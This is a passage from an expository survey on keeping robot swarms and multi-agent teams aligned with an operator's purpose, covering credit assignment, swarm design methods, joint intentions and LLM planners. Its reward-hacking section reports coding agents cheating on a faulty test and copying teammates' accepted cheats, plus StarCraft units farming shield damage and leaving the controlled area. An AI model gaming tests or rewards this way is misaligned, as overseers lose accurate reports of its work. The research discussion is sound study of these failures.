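The difference utility is still used for this. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to a task where robots spread out so that every landmark has one nearby. The team's score falls as the distance from each landmark to its closest robot grows. Each region's reward is the sum of its robots' individual differences, which gives a finer signal than removing all the region's robots at once.

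These differences work well as incentives but don't accurately measure each robot's contribution. If two robots stand side by side at a landmark, removing either one changes nothing, so both receive zero, although removing both would leave the landmark uncovered. If lifting a beam earns 10 and takes two robots, removing either one loses the full 10, so each receives 10 and their rewards add up to 20. To handle such cases, *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the team's reward as a sum of parts, each of which a particular subset of agents can obtain only by cooperating, and assigns credit separately for subsets of different sizes.

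Teams of language models have the same difficulty with messages. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), uniform credit gives a pivotal message the same weight as routine chatter. In the building search, a report that room 12 is free of gas would earn no more than a position update, and the robots would have little reason to learn that such reports matter.

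### Reward hacking

A factored system aligns the individual utilities with *G*, but it does not ensure that *G* matches the operator's intent. Reward hacking occurs when a learner finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping causes. In one, the reward is flawed, so the learner scores well by doing something its designers did not want. In the other, the reward may be reasonable, but a bug or missing constraint in the environment lets the learner bypass the task.

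*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that earns a reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery drains dangerously. If a whole fleet has this objective, and *G* counts coverage but ignores batteries, the difference utility will reward each drone for the same behaviour. The drones will also learn that behaviour more easily from the difference utility than from *G*.

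Designers try to anticipate such loopholes. In *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026), robots learning to explore without a fixed destination earn much less for turning than for moving forward. This is meant to prevent unintended policies, presumably such as spinning on the spot to collect reward. Each correction adds the designer's own idea of how to do the job. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) warns that explicitly rewarding clustering or coordination risks building in human rules of thumb.

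*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging the real task metrics separately from the training reward. Somebody outside the team can then notice that rewards are rising while casualties go unfound. Correcting the problem takes longer than editing a prompt or a bidding rule. If the robots stopped learning before the mission, a new *G* has no effect on them until somebody retrains them.

A hack can also spread from one team member to another. The evidence so far comes from AI agents that write software, not robots. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that a strategy one agent learned in training can spread to the agents it works with. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied the spread without any training, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems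 with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, and their instructions forbade cheating.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid found that a single line in the teams' prompt caused this increase. Under that line, a solution counted as accepted once it passed the tests that the agents could see. Of the agents that later saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, while on another all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

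Search robots that share a log of completed rooms might be vulnerable to something similar. If the log accepts a photograph taken from the doorway as proof of a search, other robots that read the log could copy the shortcut. Vaid's results suggest that rejecting the photograph would only partly help. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate cut the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84 when nobody had yet accepted the cheat, but 82% still cheated after the warning when the record had already accepted it. It therefore seems safer to delete a bad report from the shared log than to leave it marked as rejected.

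## Building the goal into local rules

Many swarm robots have only fixed local rules. Unlike robots that learn from a reward, they have no number that is supposed to rise when the team does well. The objective stays with the designer, who has to work out in advance what the group will do when every robot follows the rules.

### From one robot's rule to a gathering

*AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example program for the e-puck, a two-wheeled robot that can distinguish black, grey and white floor and sense other robots up to 70 cm away. The program is a probabilistic finite state machine, in which each state is a behaviour and some changes of state happen by chance. It has two states, attraction and stop. In the attraction state, the robot drives towards the robots it senses, and it switches to the stop state if the floor beneath it is black.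 In the stop state, it stands still. Ten times a second it has a 25% chance of switching back to attraction, and it always switches back if the floor is grey.

Suppose 20 of these robots are in an arena with a grey floor and one black circle. A robot that reaches the circle stops for 0.4 seconds on average, then drives for a tenth of a second, covering 1.6 cm at its top speed of 16 cm per second. If it is still on black, it stops again. On the circle it moves towards its neighbours at no more than a fifth of its top speed, while on grey floor it drives without stopping. Robots accumulate where they are slow, and those on the circle attract others within 70 cm. The group tends to gather on the circle, although the program contains no reference to a circle or to gathering. This can fail, because a robot whose neighbours are mostly outside the circle will slowly move off it.

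To predict how many robots end up on the circle, a designer can write a rate equation, which tracks the number of robots in each condition. Suppose there are *N* robots, of which *n* are on the circle. Each robot outside has a chance *a* per second of arriving, and each robot inside has a chance *b* per second of leaving. The numbers settle when arrivals balance departures:

*a*(*N* − *n*) = *bn*, so *n* = *N* × *a* / (*a* + *b*).

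With 20 robots, *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.025, about 13 robots are on the circle at any time. If *b* falls to 0.005, the number rises to about 18. But the designer can't set *b* directly. The program gives each robot a 25% chance of starting to move, but most robots that start moving are still on the circle a tenth of a second later. How often they leave depends on the size of the circle, their speed and the positions of their neighbours, so *b* changes as the circle fills.

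Researchers have used rate equations to design a few behaviours, such as clustering objects, with up to ten real robots. Francesca and colleagues conclude that no general method exists for deriving one robot's rules from a desired collective behaviour. Designers instead use trial and error, automatic search, or derivations that work for particular kinds of goal.

### Trial and error by hand

In manual design, a designer writes a rule, watches the simulated swarm, changes the rule and tries again. Garzón Ramos and Hauert (2024), in *Designing robot swarms*, compare this to solving a puzzle, which should be possible with enough time and expertise in a closed setting such as a laboratory arena. They call the design of large swarms for the real world "a mess", because the environment, other machines, regulations and costs affect one another and designers cannot deal with them separately.

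*Swarm Behaviour Evolution via Rule Sharing and Novelty Search* (2019) describes how a hand-designed swarm can fail in surroundings its designer did not foresee. The robots had to travel to a destination while virtual forces, calculated from the positions of their neighbours, held the group together. In urban environments, a robot sometimes got trapped in a hollow between connected obstacles. The others kept positioning themselves relative to it, so the whole swarm stopped. This happened in 49.2% of 120 urban runs, although the designers had never seen it during development. Rules produced by artificial evolution avoided the problem. Some robots evolved ways of staying out of such traps, while others learned to ignore trapped neighbours, which gets the swarm to its destination but presumably leaves robots behind.

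### Automatic design against a score

Automatic design replaces the designer's trial and error with a computer search. The designer defines how to score the whole group's performance, and the program looks for a controller that achieves a high score in simulation.

AutoMoDe, the approach used by Francesca and colleagues, builds controllers from ready-made parts. Its first version, Vanilla, has six behaviours (including exploration, stopping and attraction) and six kinds of transition (such as "the floor is black" or "there are many neighbours"). The search can combine these into a state machine with up to four states and up to four outgoing transitions per state. Vanilla generates random candidates and tests them in a series of simulations, dropping those that do significantly worse than others. Chocolate, the improved version, repeats this process several times, generating new candidates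 that resemble the survivors.

Francesca and colleagues compared these programs with human designers and with EvoStick, which evolves a small neural network with 50 adjustable numbers. Five doctoral students, each with about two years' experience of swarm robotics, invented five tasks for 20 e-pucks without knowing which design methods would be compared. Each student designed controllers for two tasks that other students had invented, one without restrictions and one using only Vanilla's parts. The students had four hours per task. The automatic methods had 200,000 simulation runs per task, which took about two hours and 20 minutes on a cluster with 400 processor cores.

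The team loaded the controllers onto real robots without changing them and tested each one ten times per task. The table gives the order of the methods across all five tasks.

| Study | Best | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Humans using Vanilla's parts | Vanilla | EvoStick and unrestricted humans |
| Second | Chocolate | Humans using Vanilla's parts | Vanilla |

The students were surprised that people did better with twelve fixed parts than with complete freedom. Chocolate won on a small sample, with only one controller per method for each task, and it was never tested directly against people designing without restrictions. Francesca and Birattari (2016), in *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*, found that studies proposing new methods did not typically compare them with existing ones. In a later paper, *Learning NEAT Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2023), evolved controllers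 scored higher than hand-designed ones in three of five comparisons and lower in two.

### The reality gap

A controller that works in simulation may do worse on real robots because the simulator is never exactly right, a difference roboticists call the reality gap. It affected EvoStick most. In one task, the robots had to spread over a white square and around the edge of a black circle. In four of EvoStick's ten runs on real robots, one of the two places had no robots at the end. EvoStick also did much worse on real robots than in simulation when the robots had to enter a shelter with one open side.

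Francesca and colleagues explain this as a problem of generalisation. A neural network with many adjustable numbers can fit details of the simulator that do not exist in the arena. A machine built from a few fixed parts is less able to, which would also explain why the restricted humans did better than the unrestricted ones. Restriction narrows the gap between simulation and reality but does not remove it. When the robots had to form a connected network covering as much floor as possible, Chocolate, Vanilla and the restricted humans all performed noticeably differently in reality. The task depends on measuring distances between robots, and the e-puck's distance sensor is imprecise and sensitive to battery level and lighting.

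A group can therefore depart from the operator's intent even if the score is right and the search succeeds. No robot can detect this failure, because its controller does not contain the score the group reached in simulation.

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

The score may also not measure what the designer wanted. One of the students' tasks was to cover the arena while staying out of three black areas. The score was the average distance, at the end of the two minutes, from a point in the arena to the nearest robot outside the black areas, so a robot could spend most of the run in a black area and leave just before the end without affecting the score. If the black areas were rooms full of gas, this score would not express the fire officer's rule.

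Kaiser and Hamann (2024), in *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, warn that a very specific score can exclude original solutions. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) adds that good scores become harder to write as tasks grow more complex. Designers still rely partly on trial and error. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design*, for example, tunes the reward weights in a pilot phase.

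In one well-documented case, simulated soldiers in the computer game StarCraft II exploited their score as a group. *AI Finds A Way* includes an account by Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped create a benchmark in which a separate learning agent controls each unit of an army. The designers wanted the units to coordinate and defeat the enemy quickly. A reward for victory alone gives little guidance during training, so they rewarded damage, measured as the enemy's loss of hit points or shield points.

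Some enemies belonged to the Protoss, whose shields regenerate. If such an enemy has 100 hit points and 50 shield points, killing it immediately earns 150 points. If the units instead keep destroying the shield and letting it regenerate, they earn 50 points each time, so after four rounds they have 200 and can still kill the enemy. The trained units did this, letting enemies recover when they could have killed them. The score treated damage as a sign of progress towards victory, but regenerating shields let units keep doing damage without getting closer to winning.

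The designers corrected the reward, but in experiments that did not reward damage, the units found another way to score. Rewards rose during training, and the researchers thought the units were learning to fight. The rewards looked like those of a successful army, so the researchers had to watch the battles to discover that the units had learned to run out of the area where the learning agents controlled them. StarCraft's built-in program then took over and fought competently. The researchers fixed this by changing how the simulator handled its boundary.

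### Deriving rules with a proof

For some goals, a designer can derive local rules from the desired result and prove that they lead to it. Coppola, Guo and colleagues do this in *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm* (2018) for identical robots that must form a pattern. The robots cannot communicate and have no access to their positions, the size of the swarm or a description of the pattern.

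The designer first draws the pattern and notes what each robot in it would sense nearby. These are the desired local states. A robot in one of them stays where it is. A robot in any other state waits while a neighbour is moving, and otherwise makes a safe move if it can. A move is safe if the robot can sense that the space it is moving into is empty, and if the move keeps it and its former neighbours connected.

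The method then checks whether the robots could all come to rest in some other pattern. Suppose the designer wants five robots to form an L with two equal arms, and each robot can sense only the spaces immediately to its north, east, south and west. Three robots make up the bottom row, and two more stand in a column above its right-hand end. The five robots sense neighbours in these directions:

- east only
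- east and west
- west and north
- north and south
- south only

The same local states also fit an L with four robots in the bottom row and one above the last of them. Each robot would be in a desired state and stop, even though the group had formed the wrong shape. The check would therefore reject the intended pattern for these sensors, and the designer would need longer-range sensors.

If the pattern is the only arrangement in which the swarm can come to rest, a second check tests whether the robots can always reach it. Coppola and colleagues examine how one robot's local state can change when it or a neighbour moves, because examining every arrangement of a large swarm would take far too long. If these changes meet certain conditions, some sequence of moves leads to the pattern from any connected starting position, and the robots cannot get caught in an endless loop. This check takes the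 same effort for a swarm of any size.

The proof assumes that the robots start out connected, share a compass direction, and sense their neighbours accurately, and that there are exactly as many robots as the pattern needs. If one breaks down, the guarantee no longer applies, and the others cannot work out why they can't finish because they have no count of the robots. Coppola and colleagues tested the method in simulation, and the robots formed the patterns without colliding or separating.

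A top-down method can also store the objective on the robots. Chen, Sun and Kress-Gazit, in *Distributed Control of Robotic Swarms from Reactive High-level Specifications*, turn a temporal logic formula into an automaton and give every robot a copy. Each robot can look up which formation comes next, unlike the robots in the L. In their example, robots form triangles in three rooms until they detect danger, then surround targets in two other rooms. The robots use auctions to decide which of them goes where. But the swarm reacts to danger only after finishing its current move, so the fire officer could not use this automaton for an immediate retreat.

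### Drawing the goal on a map

In *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2023), Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues let the operator draw the objective on a touchscreen map by shading areas to explore in blue and areas to avoid in green. Every robot receives the drawing as a grid of numbers, in which blue is 1, green is 0 and, if the drawing contains both colours, everything else is 0.5. The program scales these numbers into a distribution that sets the share of the swarm's time each place should get.

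The robots use ergodic control, which makes the time they spend in each place match this distribution. To compare the two, the program describes each as a sum of cosine waves, from coarse to fine. The spectral coefficient *φₖ* gives the amount of wave *k* in the drawing, and *cₖ* gives the amount in the record of where the robots have been. Apart from a constant factor, the robots reduce

*E* = Σ *Λₖ*(*cₖ* − *φₖ*)², with *Λₖ* = (1 + |*k*|²)^(−3/2) on a flat map.

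The weight *Λₖ* makes coarse differences count more than fine ones. The coarsest wave across the map has a weight of about 0.35, and a wave with *k* = (5, 5) has one of about 0.003, so an equal error in the finer wave counts about 130 times less.

The command doesn't depend on the size of the swarm because *cₖ* is an average over all the robots, not a sum. Suppose a drawing assigns three quarters of the time to a hospital ward and one quarter to the offices. Four robots can match it by keeping three in the ward and one in the offices, and a single robot can match it by spending 45 minutes of each hour in the ward and the rest in the offices. The robots exchange their *cₖ* values and each calculates its own next move, so each robot's calculation doesn't grow as others join. If a robot loses contact, it continues to match the drawing by itself.

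Meyer and colleagues gave simulated swarms of 10, 25 and 50 robots the same drawing, which marked two areas to explore and two to avoid. All three swarms came close to the target distribution after about 20 minutes. In another run, a simulated electromagnetic pulse disabled every robot in one of two target areas, and some of the remaining robots moved there without a new command.

The field test took place in December 2019, in a swarm programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Four rovers started, but hardware faults soon left only two, which still followed three successive drawings. In a separate test with four rovers, the team marked a valuable target in the centre and then changed it to a danger, and the rovers took about 40 seconds to move away. The rovers also kept covering the area through long network failures. Meyer and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the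 overall distribution changing slowly compared with the robots' movements. The tests show that the method runs on real machines, but two to four rovers are too few to test the claim about size.

The same command produces different results in swarms of different sizes. When Meyer and colleagues scattered tags around the simulated environment, the swarm of 50 robots found the most and the swarm of 10 found the fewest. All three swarms could still match the drawing, because *E* measures where the robots spend their time, not what they find. An operator who takes a low *E* to mean the search is complete could therefore stop too early.

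The drawing is also a poor way to state a prohibition, because robots can cross a green area quickly with little effect on their average. Meyer and colleagues use only ten waves in each direction, so details much narrower than a ninth of the map blur into their surroundings. On a map 90 metres wide, a two-metre exit corridor would largely disappear. The drawing cannot specify an order of events, such as a gas check before entry.

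These robots have part of the objective, since each carries the drawing and can calculate how far the group is from matching it. The operator can also replace the drawing in seconds, which is a large advantage over fixed rules. But the robots have no record of why the operator shaded the ward.

### Controllers written by language models

Language models can now write the code that swarm robots run, and *GenSwarm* (2025) uses them to generate and deploy such code. In *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms* (2025), Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich had a swarm request new code during a mission. In simulation, 25 ground robots and 9 drones had to move forward in a square formation through 15 obstacles, but had no code for avoiding them. One robot temporarily acted as the "brain" and collected information from the others. When it had made no progress for long enough, it sent its data to the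 LLM DeepSeek R1 with the request to "check what happened and improve my code". It then passed the new program to its neighbours, which passed it on.

The swarm completed 17 of 20 trials. In the other three, some robots stayed stuck behind obstacles while the rest finished the mission. The new code had removed the brain's only check for stuck robots. In the published pseudocode, this check is part of the mission program, which the LLM's reply replaces. The pseudocode also summarises the goal given to the LLM as moving forward at a desired speed, but the researchers counted a trial as successful only when the last robot had passed the last obstacle. The new code could therefore satisfy the stated goal and still leave robots behind. Zhu and colleagues suggest separating code that an LLM may change from code that it may not, and the stuck-robot check would be an obvious candidate for protection.

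In *Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026), an untrained operator demonstrates a gesture and describes the behaviour it should trigger. The LLM then writes state machines that the robots run themselves, so it plays no part in live operation. In simulation, operators used the system to steer 50 robots through a maze and to split them into two groups. The program compiles each piece of code before accepting it, which stops code with syntax errors from reaching the robots but does not check whether the code does what the operator meant. The LLM's instructions forbid it to ask the operator for feedback on the code, and the operator has to judge the code from the robots' behaviour.

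Neither system solves the problem of finding local rules that produce a desired collective result. Zhu and colleagues' brain robot uses the LLM to write the group's behaviour directly, and the *Auto-HSI* prototype relies on a central control station. Nazzari and colleagues leave fully self-coordinating swarms to future work.

### When the goal becomes wrong

Suppose the fire officer wants the robots to gather on a black mat by the exit after the search, and a designer gives them the two-state program for the black circle. The fire leaves a patch of soot on an upstairs floor. Some robots stop when they reach the soot, others drive towards them, and a crowd forms. Every robot is following its program correctly, and none can report a mistake because none has a record of a mat or an exit to compare with the black floor beneath it.

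The robots might also gather on the right mat just as the ceiling above it starts to collapse. They will keep gathering there even though the mat is now the wrong place. A designer could add a rule about heat or falling debris, but only for dangers that somebody has foreseen. For other dangers, a person who knows the purpose has to notice the problem and load different rules, which may have to be designed first.

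Storing the objective on every robot would only partly solve this. Zhu and colleagues point out that, for most tasks, robots with only local information would take too long to agree on how well the whole group is doing. A robot on the soot could compare its position with a stored map of the exit, but it could not easily tell whether the other rooms still needed searching.

Defenders of simple rules reply that simplicity makes a swarm robust and easier to analyse. A robot with no copy of the objective cannot misread it or hold an outdated version. A four-state machine is much easier to inspect than a neural network, and engineers can use model checking to search a model of it exhaustively for violations. Coppola and colleagues' proof is possible because their robots react only to what they currently sense. The e-puck experiments also suggest that simple controllers transfer better to real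 robots.

Analysability is the stronger argument in this reply. Wei (2018), in *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, notes that people often consider swarms dependable, but that little evidence or theory shows that all of them are. Robustness depends on the particular rules. The swarm that stopped for its trapped members had simple rules, and those rules turned one robot's problem into a failure of the whole group. Designers can use analysis to find such faults before a mission if their model includes the right obstacles, but analysis gives the robots no information about later changes in the officer's needs.

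## Keeping subgoals tied to the purpose during a mission

Suppose a camera robot is heading to search room 7 when a fire crew leads everybody out of it. Searching room 7 is still possible, and no robot has done it yet, but it no longer helps anyone. A robot that follows only fixed rules or a list of rooms will search it anyway. A robot that saw the crew leave could drop the search, but its teammates might then wait for its report or send another robot. Somebody has to detect that a subgoal no longer serves its purpose, and the rest of the team has to find out.

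### Joint intentions

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) asks what keeps a team together when its members learn different things. In its example of a two-car convoy, driver A leads driver B until B recognises the route home. Suppose each driver intends to do their part only as long as the other does. A could then speed off without a signal after realising that A doesn't know where B lives. Even considerate drivers can lose each other if B pulls over with engine trouble and A concludes that B now knows the way. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts a convoy with ordinary traffic, where signs and rules coordinate the drivers without making them a team.

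Levesque and colleagues define a stronger bond, the joint persistent goal. Let *p* be the goal and *q* the reason for pursuing it. Two agents have a joint persistent goal if three conditions hold:

- They mutually believe that *p* is not yet true. Mutual belief means that each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end.
- They mutually believe that both want *p* to become true.
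- Until they mutually believe that *p* is achieved, that *p* is impossible or that *q* is false, they mutually believe that each has *p* as a weak goal.

An agent has *p* as a weak goal if it still wants to achieve *p*, or if it has privately discovered that *p* is achieved or impossible and wants this to be mutually believed. An agent that makes such a discovery may stop working on *p*, but it must tell its partner. It may not give up merely because it suspects that its partner has given up.

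For room 7, *p* is "we have searched room 7" and *q* is "somebody may still be in there". The evacuation makes *q* false, but *p* is neither achieved nor impossible. Under the 1990 definition, the duty to inform covers only discoveries about *p*, so a robot that saw the crew leave would have to keep wanting to search the room and would have no duty to tell its partner why the search was pointless. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* uses a version that extends the duty to irrelevant goals, meaning those whose *q* is false. This helps only if an engineer has given the robot *q*, because a robot given only "search room 7" has no reason for the search that it could check against what it sees.

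Levesque and colleagues assume that agents can always reach mutual belief. Robots with an unreliable radio can't be sure of reaching it, because a sender needs a confirmation, the other robot needs to know that the confirmation arrived, and so on. To get around this, Levesque and colleagues suggest writing an expiry time into *q*. A subgroup in the basement could then treat its commitment to the boiler room as over after forty minutes, even if it had heard nothing from the others.

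### Joint intentions in practice

Tambe built joint intentions into a program called STEAM and used it for teams of simulated helicopter pilots in a military training simulator. Programmers had previously written a separate coordination plan for each situation they foresaw. These plans failed in unexpected ways in exercises in 1995 and 1996. One commander broke off a fight and flew home alone, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. Another company waited indefinitely for a report from its only scout, which had crashed into a hillside.

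STEAM gives each pilot an explicit record of the team's activities, separate from its own actions. To start an activity, a leader broadcasts a request and the members confirm. The engineer lists the conditions that make the activity achieved, impossible or irrelevant. If a pilot comes to believe that one of these conditions holds, and its copy of the team's shared beliefs doesn't include this, it tells the others so that everyone ends the activity. For example, a pilot that sees tanks on the route announces that the flight plan is off and gives the tanks' position instead of taking evasive action alone.

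The engineer can also specify which roles an activity needs. If waiting at the holding point requires both a scout and a main group, losing the only scout makes the activity impossible. The pilots then look for a replacement who can scout and has no critical duty elsewhere. If they find none, they go home. In a building search, the same mechanism could release a camera robot that was waiting at room 12 for a broken gas robot.

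Sending every such message is expensive, so a STEAM agent sends one only if

*τ* × *C*ₘₜ > *C*꜀.

Here *τ* is the probability that the team does not already share the information, *C*ₘₜ is the cost of the resulting confusion, and *C*꜀ is the cost of the message. If a message costs 1 and a wasted search costs 20, a robot should report the evacuation of room 7 whenever there is more than a 5% chance that its teammates don't know. In practice, STEAM uses only low, medium and high values, and an engineer supplies the costs.

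Tambe compared three versions of a four-pilot team under six sets of conditions. One always communicated, one used the rule, and a near-silent one sent only messages with very high stakes. The first two completed every mission, but the first sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as the second, and its simulation could no longer run in real time with more than six pilots. The near-silent team got stuck on the way to the battle position even under normal conditions. In a separate simulation of transport helicopters, a near-silent team managed with one or two messages, but it performed inappropriately when Tambe made the transports arrive late.

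Using a general model of teamwork also reduced the programming work. The transport pilots reused all 283 of STEAM's rules, although a simulated soccer team could use only 110. When human pilots asked that the helicopters avoid enemy vehicles, the programmers added one condition for ending the flight plan and wrote the evasive manoeuvres, while STEAM handled the coordination.

These results come from simulated pilots and soccer players, not physical robots, and one of STEAM's assumptions would be risky in a building. To estimate *τ*, STEAM assumes that agents in the same place sense the same things. But a gas robot and a camera robot in the same doorway sense different things, so the gas robot might detect gas and not send a message because it assumes the camera robot has detected it too.

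### Passing a task on with its limits

Joint intentions describe what teammates owe each other once they share a goal. Doherty and Heintz, in *A Delegation-Based Cooperative Robotic Framework*, formalise the request that gives one agent's goal to another. They write it as

Delegate(*A*, *B*, task, constraints),

where *A* asks *B* to do the task. The task is a pair (*α*, *φ*) of a plan *α* and a goal *φ*. Before delegating, *A* must have the goal *φ*, believe that *B* can achieve it and believe that it depends on *B* for this. Afterwards *B* also has the goal, is committed to the plan and believes that *A* has the goal. The request sets how much autonomy *B* has. If *A* gives only a goal and few constraints, *B* can choose its own method. If *A* gives a fixed sequence of actions and many constraints, *B* has little freedom.

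*B* may do the task itself or delegate parts of it to others, who can do the same. The result is a tree of tasks, each with a start time, an end time and a robot responsible for it. Suppose a coordinator has to deal with room 12 between minutes 0 and 10. The gas check runs from *t*₁ to *t*₂ and the search from *t*₃ to *t*₄, with

0 ≤ *t*₁ < *t*₂ ≤ *t*₃ < *t*₄ ≤ 10.

If the only available gas robot can't start before minute 8 and needs three minutes, no schedule satisfies these constraints, and the delegation fails before any robot leaves. The constraints still apply when the coordinator passes the search to a camera robot, so the gas check has to come first.

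An agent that delegates a task may not pass on the reason for it. Suppose the fire officer delegates "get everybody off the second floor" to a coordinator, which then delegates "scan room 7" to a camera robot. The robot's goal *φ* may be only that somebody has scanned the room. The robot knows that the coordinator wants this, but the formula does not require the coordinator to explain why. Doherty and Heintz, who implemented the framework as a prototype on unmanned aircraft with a case study on the emergency services, point out that "can do the task" is only a belief about the future, even under the best conditions.

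### Passing on the reason

Armies have long dealt with this problem by telling subordinates what an operation is for. *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, examines what robots could take from this practice. A commander's intent is a short written statement of an operation's purpose, its key tasks and the conditions that count as success. Soldiers receive the intent of commanders up to two levels above them. If their own task becomes impossible or pointless, they can change the plan, provided the new one still serves the operation's purpose. The army calls this "disciplined initiative".

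Commander's intent passes reasons down the chain, whereas delegation, as Doherty and Heintz use the term, passes limits. The table shows what the reason could add for the camera robot.

| Event | Robot that has only "search room 7" | Robot that also has "find anyone who still needs help" |
|---|---|---|
| A crew evacuates room 7 | Searches the empty room | Reports the evacuation and asks for another room |
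| A casualty crawls out into the corridor | Drives past to reach the room | Stops and reports the casualty |
| The door is jammed | Reports that it failed | Looks through the window or requests a robot that can open the door |

The same freedom lets a robot make mistakes. It might see two adults leave room 7 and conclude that the room is empty while a child is hiding under a bed. It might also enter room 12 before the gas check because finding casualties seems more important. The officer can prevent the second mistake by making the gas rule a constraint that the robot can't override for any reason, but a constraint can't prevent the first. Under STEAM's rules, a mistaken announcement about room 7 would also make the whole team end the search.

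Trained people often misread intent too. Holder describes an experiment by Shattuck in which battalion commanders wrote orders with a statement of intent, and their company commanders had to respond to unexpected events. In some cases the assigned task had become impossible, but its larger purpose could still be achieved. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of 32 responses matched their intent, but 6 of those were poor matches, leaving 11 better ones, about a third of the total. How long the officers had worked together made no significant difference. Some disagreed about what "delay" meant.

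According to Holder, an experiment by Winner and colleagues found that people interpreted a statement of intent more consistently and adapted better when it gave priorities than when it prescribed actions. Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, likewise represents part of an operator's intent as a ranked list of qualities, with a separate list of constraints on how to do the work. A fire officer could rank speed above thoroughness and list the gas rule as a constraint.

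Holder also recommends letting the human confirm that the robot has understood. Soldiers do this with a backbrief, in which subordinates explain their plan to the commander. A robot that announces "I will skip room 7 because two people left it" gives the officer a chance to ask about the child. Automatic checks are less developed. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes distinguishing a change of priorities after new intelligence from the pursuit of a wrong interpretation of intent as an open challenge.

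### An LLM that keeps replanning

*Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a central language model holds the mission's purpose and is called again whenever the situation changes. The mission has no end. Robots have to find people and escort them to safety while fire spreads through a city and people keep appearing and moving. Earlier LLM planners do badly at this because their prompts grow with every exchange, their reasoning gets worse as the number of robots and targets grows, and they stop looking once they have seen every place.

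The system addresses these problems as follows:

1. Each prompt contains the mission, its priorities and a fresh summary of the current state instead of the full history. The summary covers the map, the robots, pending tasks and recent failures.
2. The LLM can hand some robots over to a multi-agent protocol, a program that coordinates them without further instructions. In the experiments this was an ergodic coverage program, similar in aim to Meyer and colleagues' method. The LLM only chooses which robots join it.
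3. For the other robots, the LLM writes subtasks and their order. A program checks that the actions and places exist, and an optimiser assigns the subtasks to ground robots so as to minimise total time.
4. The summary shows how long ago the robots last observed each region. The system calls the LLM again when a task fails, when the robots finish their tasks, or when something relevant changes on the map.

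In an episode closely resembling the evacuation of room 7, the map at step 34 of a simulation showed people in two regions, and an escort was on its way to one of them. By step 41, robots had rechecked both regions and found them empty, and two people had turned up in a third. The LLM cancelled the escort, ordered searches around the two empty regions and sent an escort to the new location. A robot given only the task "go to this region and escort the people there" would have arrived at an empty street.

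Mendoza and colleagues tested the system on a simulated grid of 100 regions, each 250 metres square, over 500 steps of 100 seconds each. They compared it with versions that each lacked one of its parts and with the mechanisms of two earlier planners, including the one by Borate and colleagues.

| Version | People rescued | Steps until rescue | Calls to the LLM | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
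| Full system | 98.1% | 102.3 | 32.4 | 0.41 |
| Full history instead of a summary | 83.1% | 105.2 | 25.8 | 1.16 |
| No multi-agent protocol | 93.1% | 82.1 | 62.0 | 0.89 |
| SPINE-HT, an earlier planner | 89% | 106.9 | 33.6 | 2.40 |
| Mechanisms from Borate and colleagues | 32.5% | 90.1 | 14.2 | 0.45 |

Tokens are the units of text that an LLM reads and writes. The time until rescue counts only people who were rescued, so a version that misses the hard cases can look fast. Still, the version without a protocol was about a fifth faster than the full system and rescued nearly as many people. With about 35 people per run, the difference between rescuing 98.1% and 93.1% is fewer than two people, and each version had only five runs.

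The version with Borate and colleagues' mechanisms failed because it called the LLM only when something happened, and the LLM's decisions left fewer robots looking for new events that would have triggered another call. The LLM repeatedly reasoned that no more exploration was needed because the robots had seen every region once, and it often sent the fast drones to escort people. The comparison is not entirely fair to the original planner, because Mendoza and colleagues removed its chat interface and its ability to judge which observations mattered.

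Showing the age of observations made a similar difference in their own system. In one run, the prompt showed that the robots had not visited one region for 202 steps. The LLM assigned all three drones to coverage, and they found the last group of people. When the prompt omitted these ages, the map looked complete, the LLM gave the drones other work, and no robot found the group.

The method depends on treating reports of "clear" as uncertain. In the simulation, a drone that overlooks people reports the region as clear, so the coverage program gives that region less weight and is less likely to send a drone back. The LLM could then cancel a valid rescue for the same reason that it correctly cancelled the escort. The user must also specify in advance which kinds of change should trigger a new call. No physical robots took part, and Mendoza and colleagues leave instructions from people during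 the mission to future work.

### Goal drift in language-model agents

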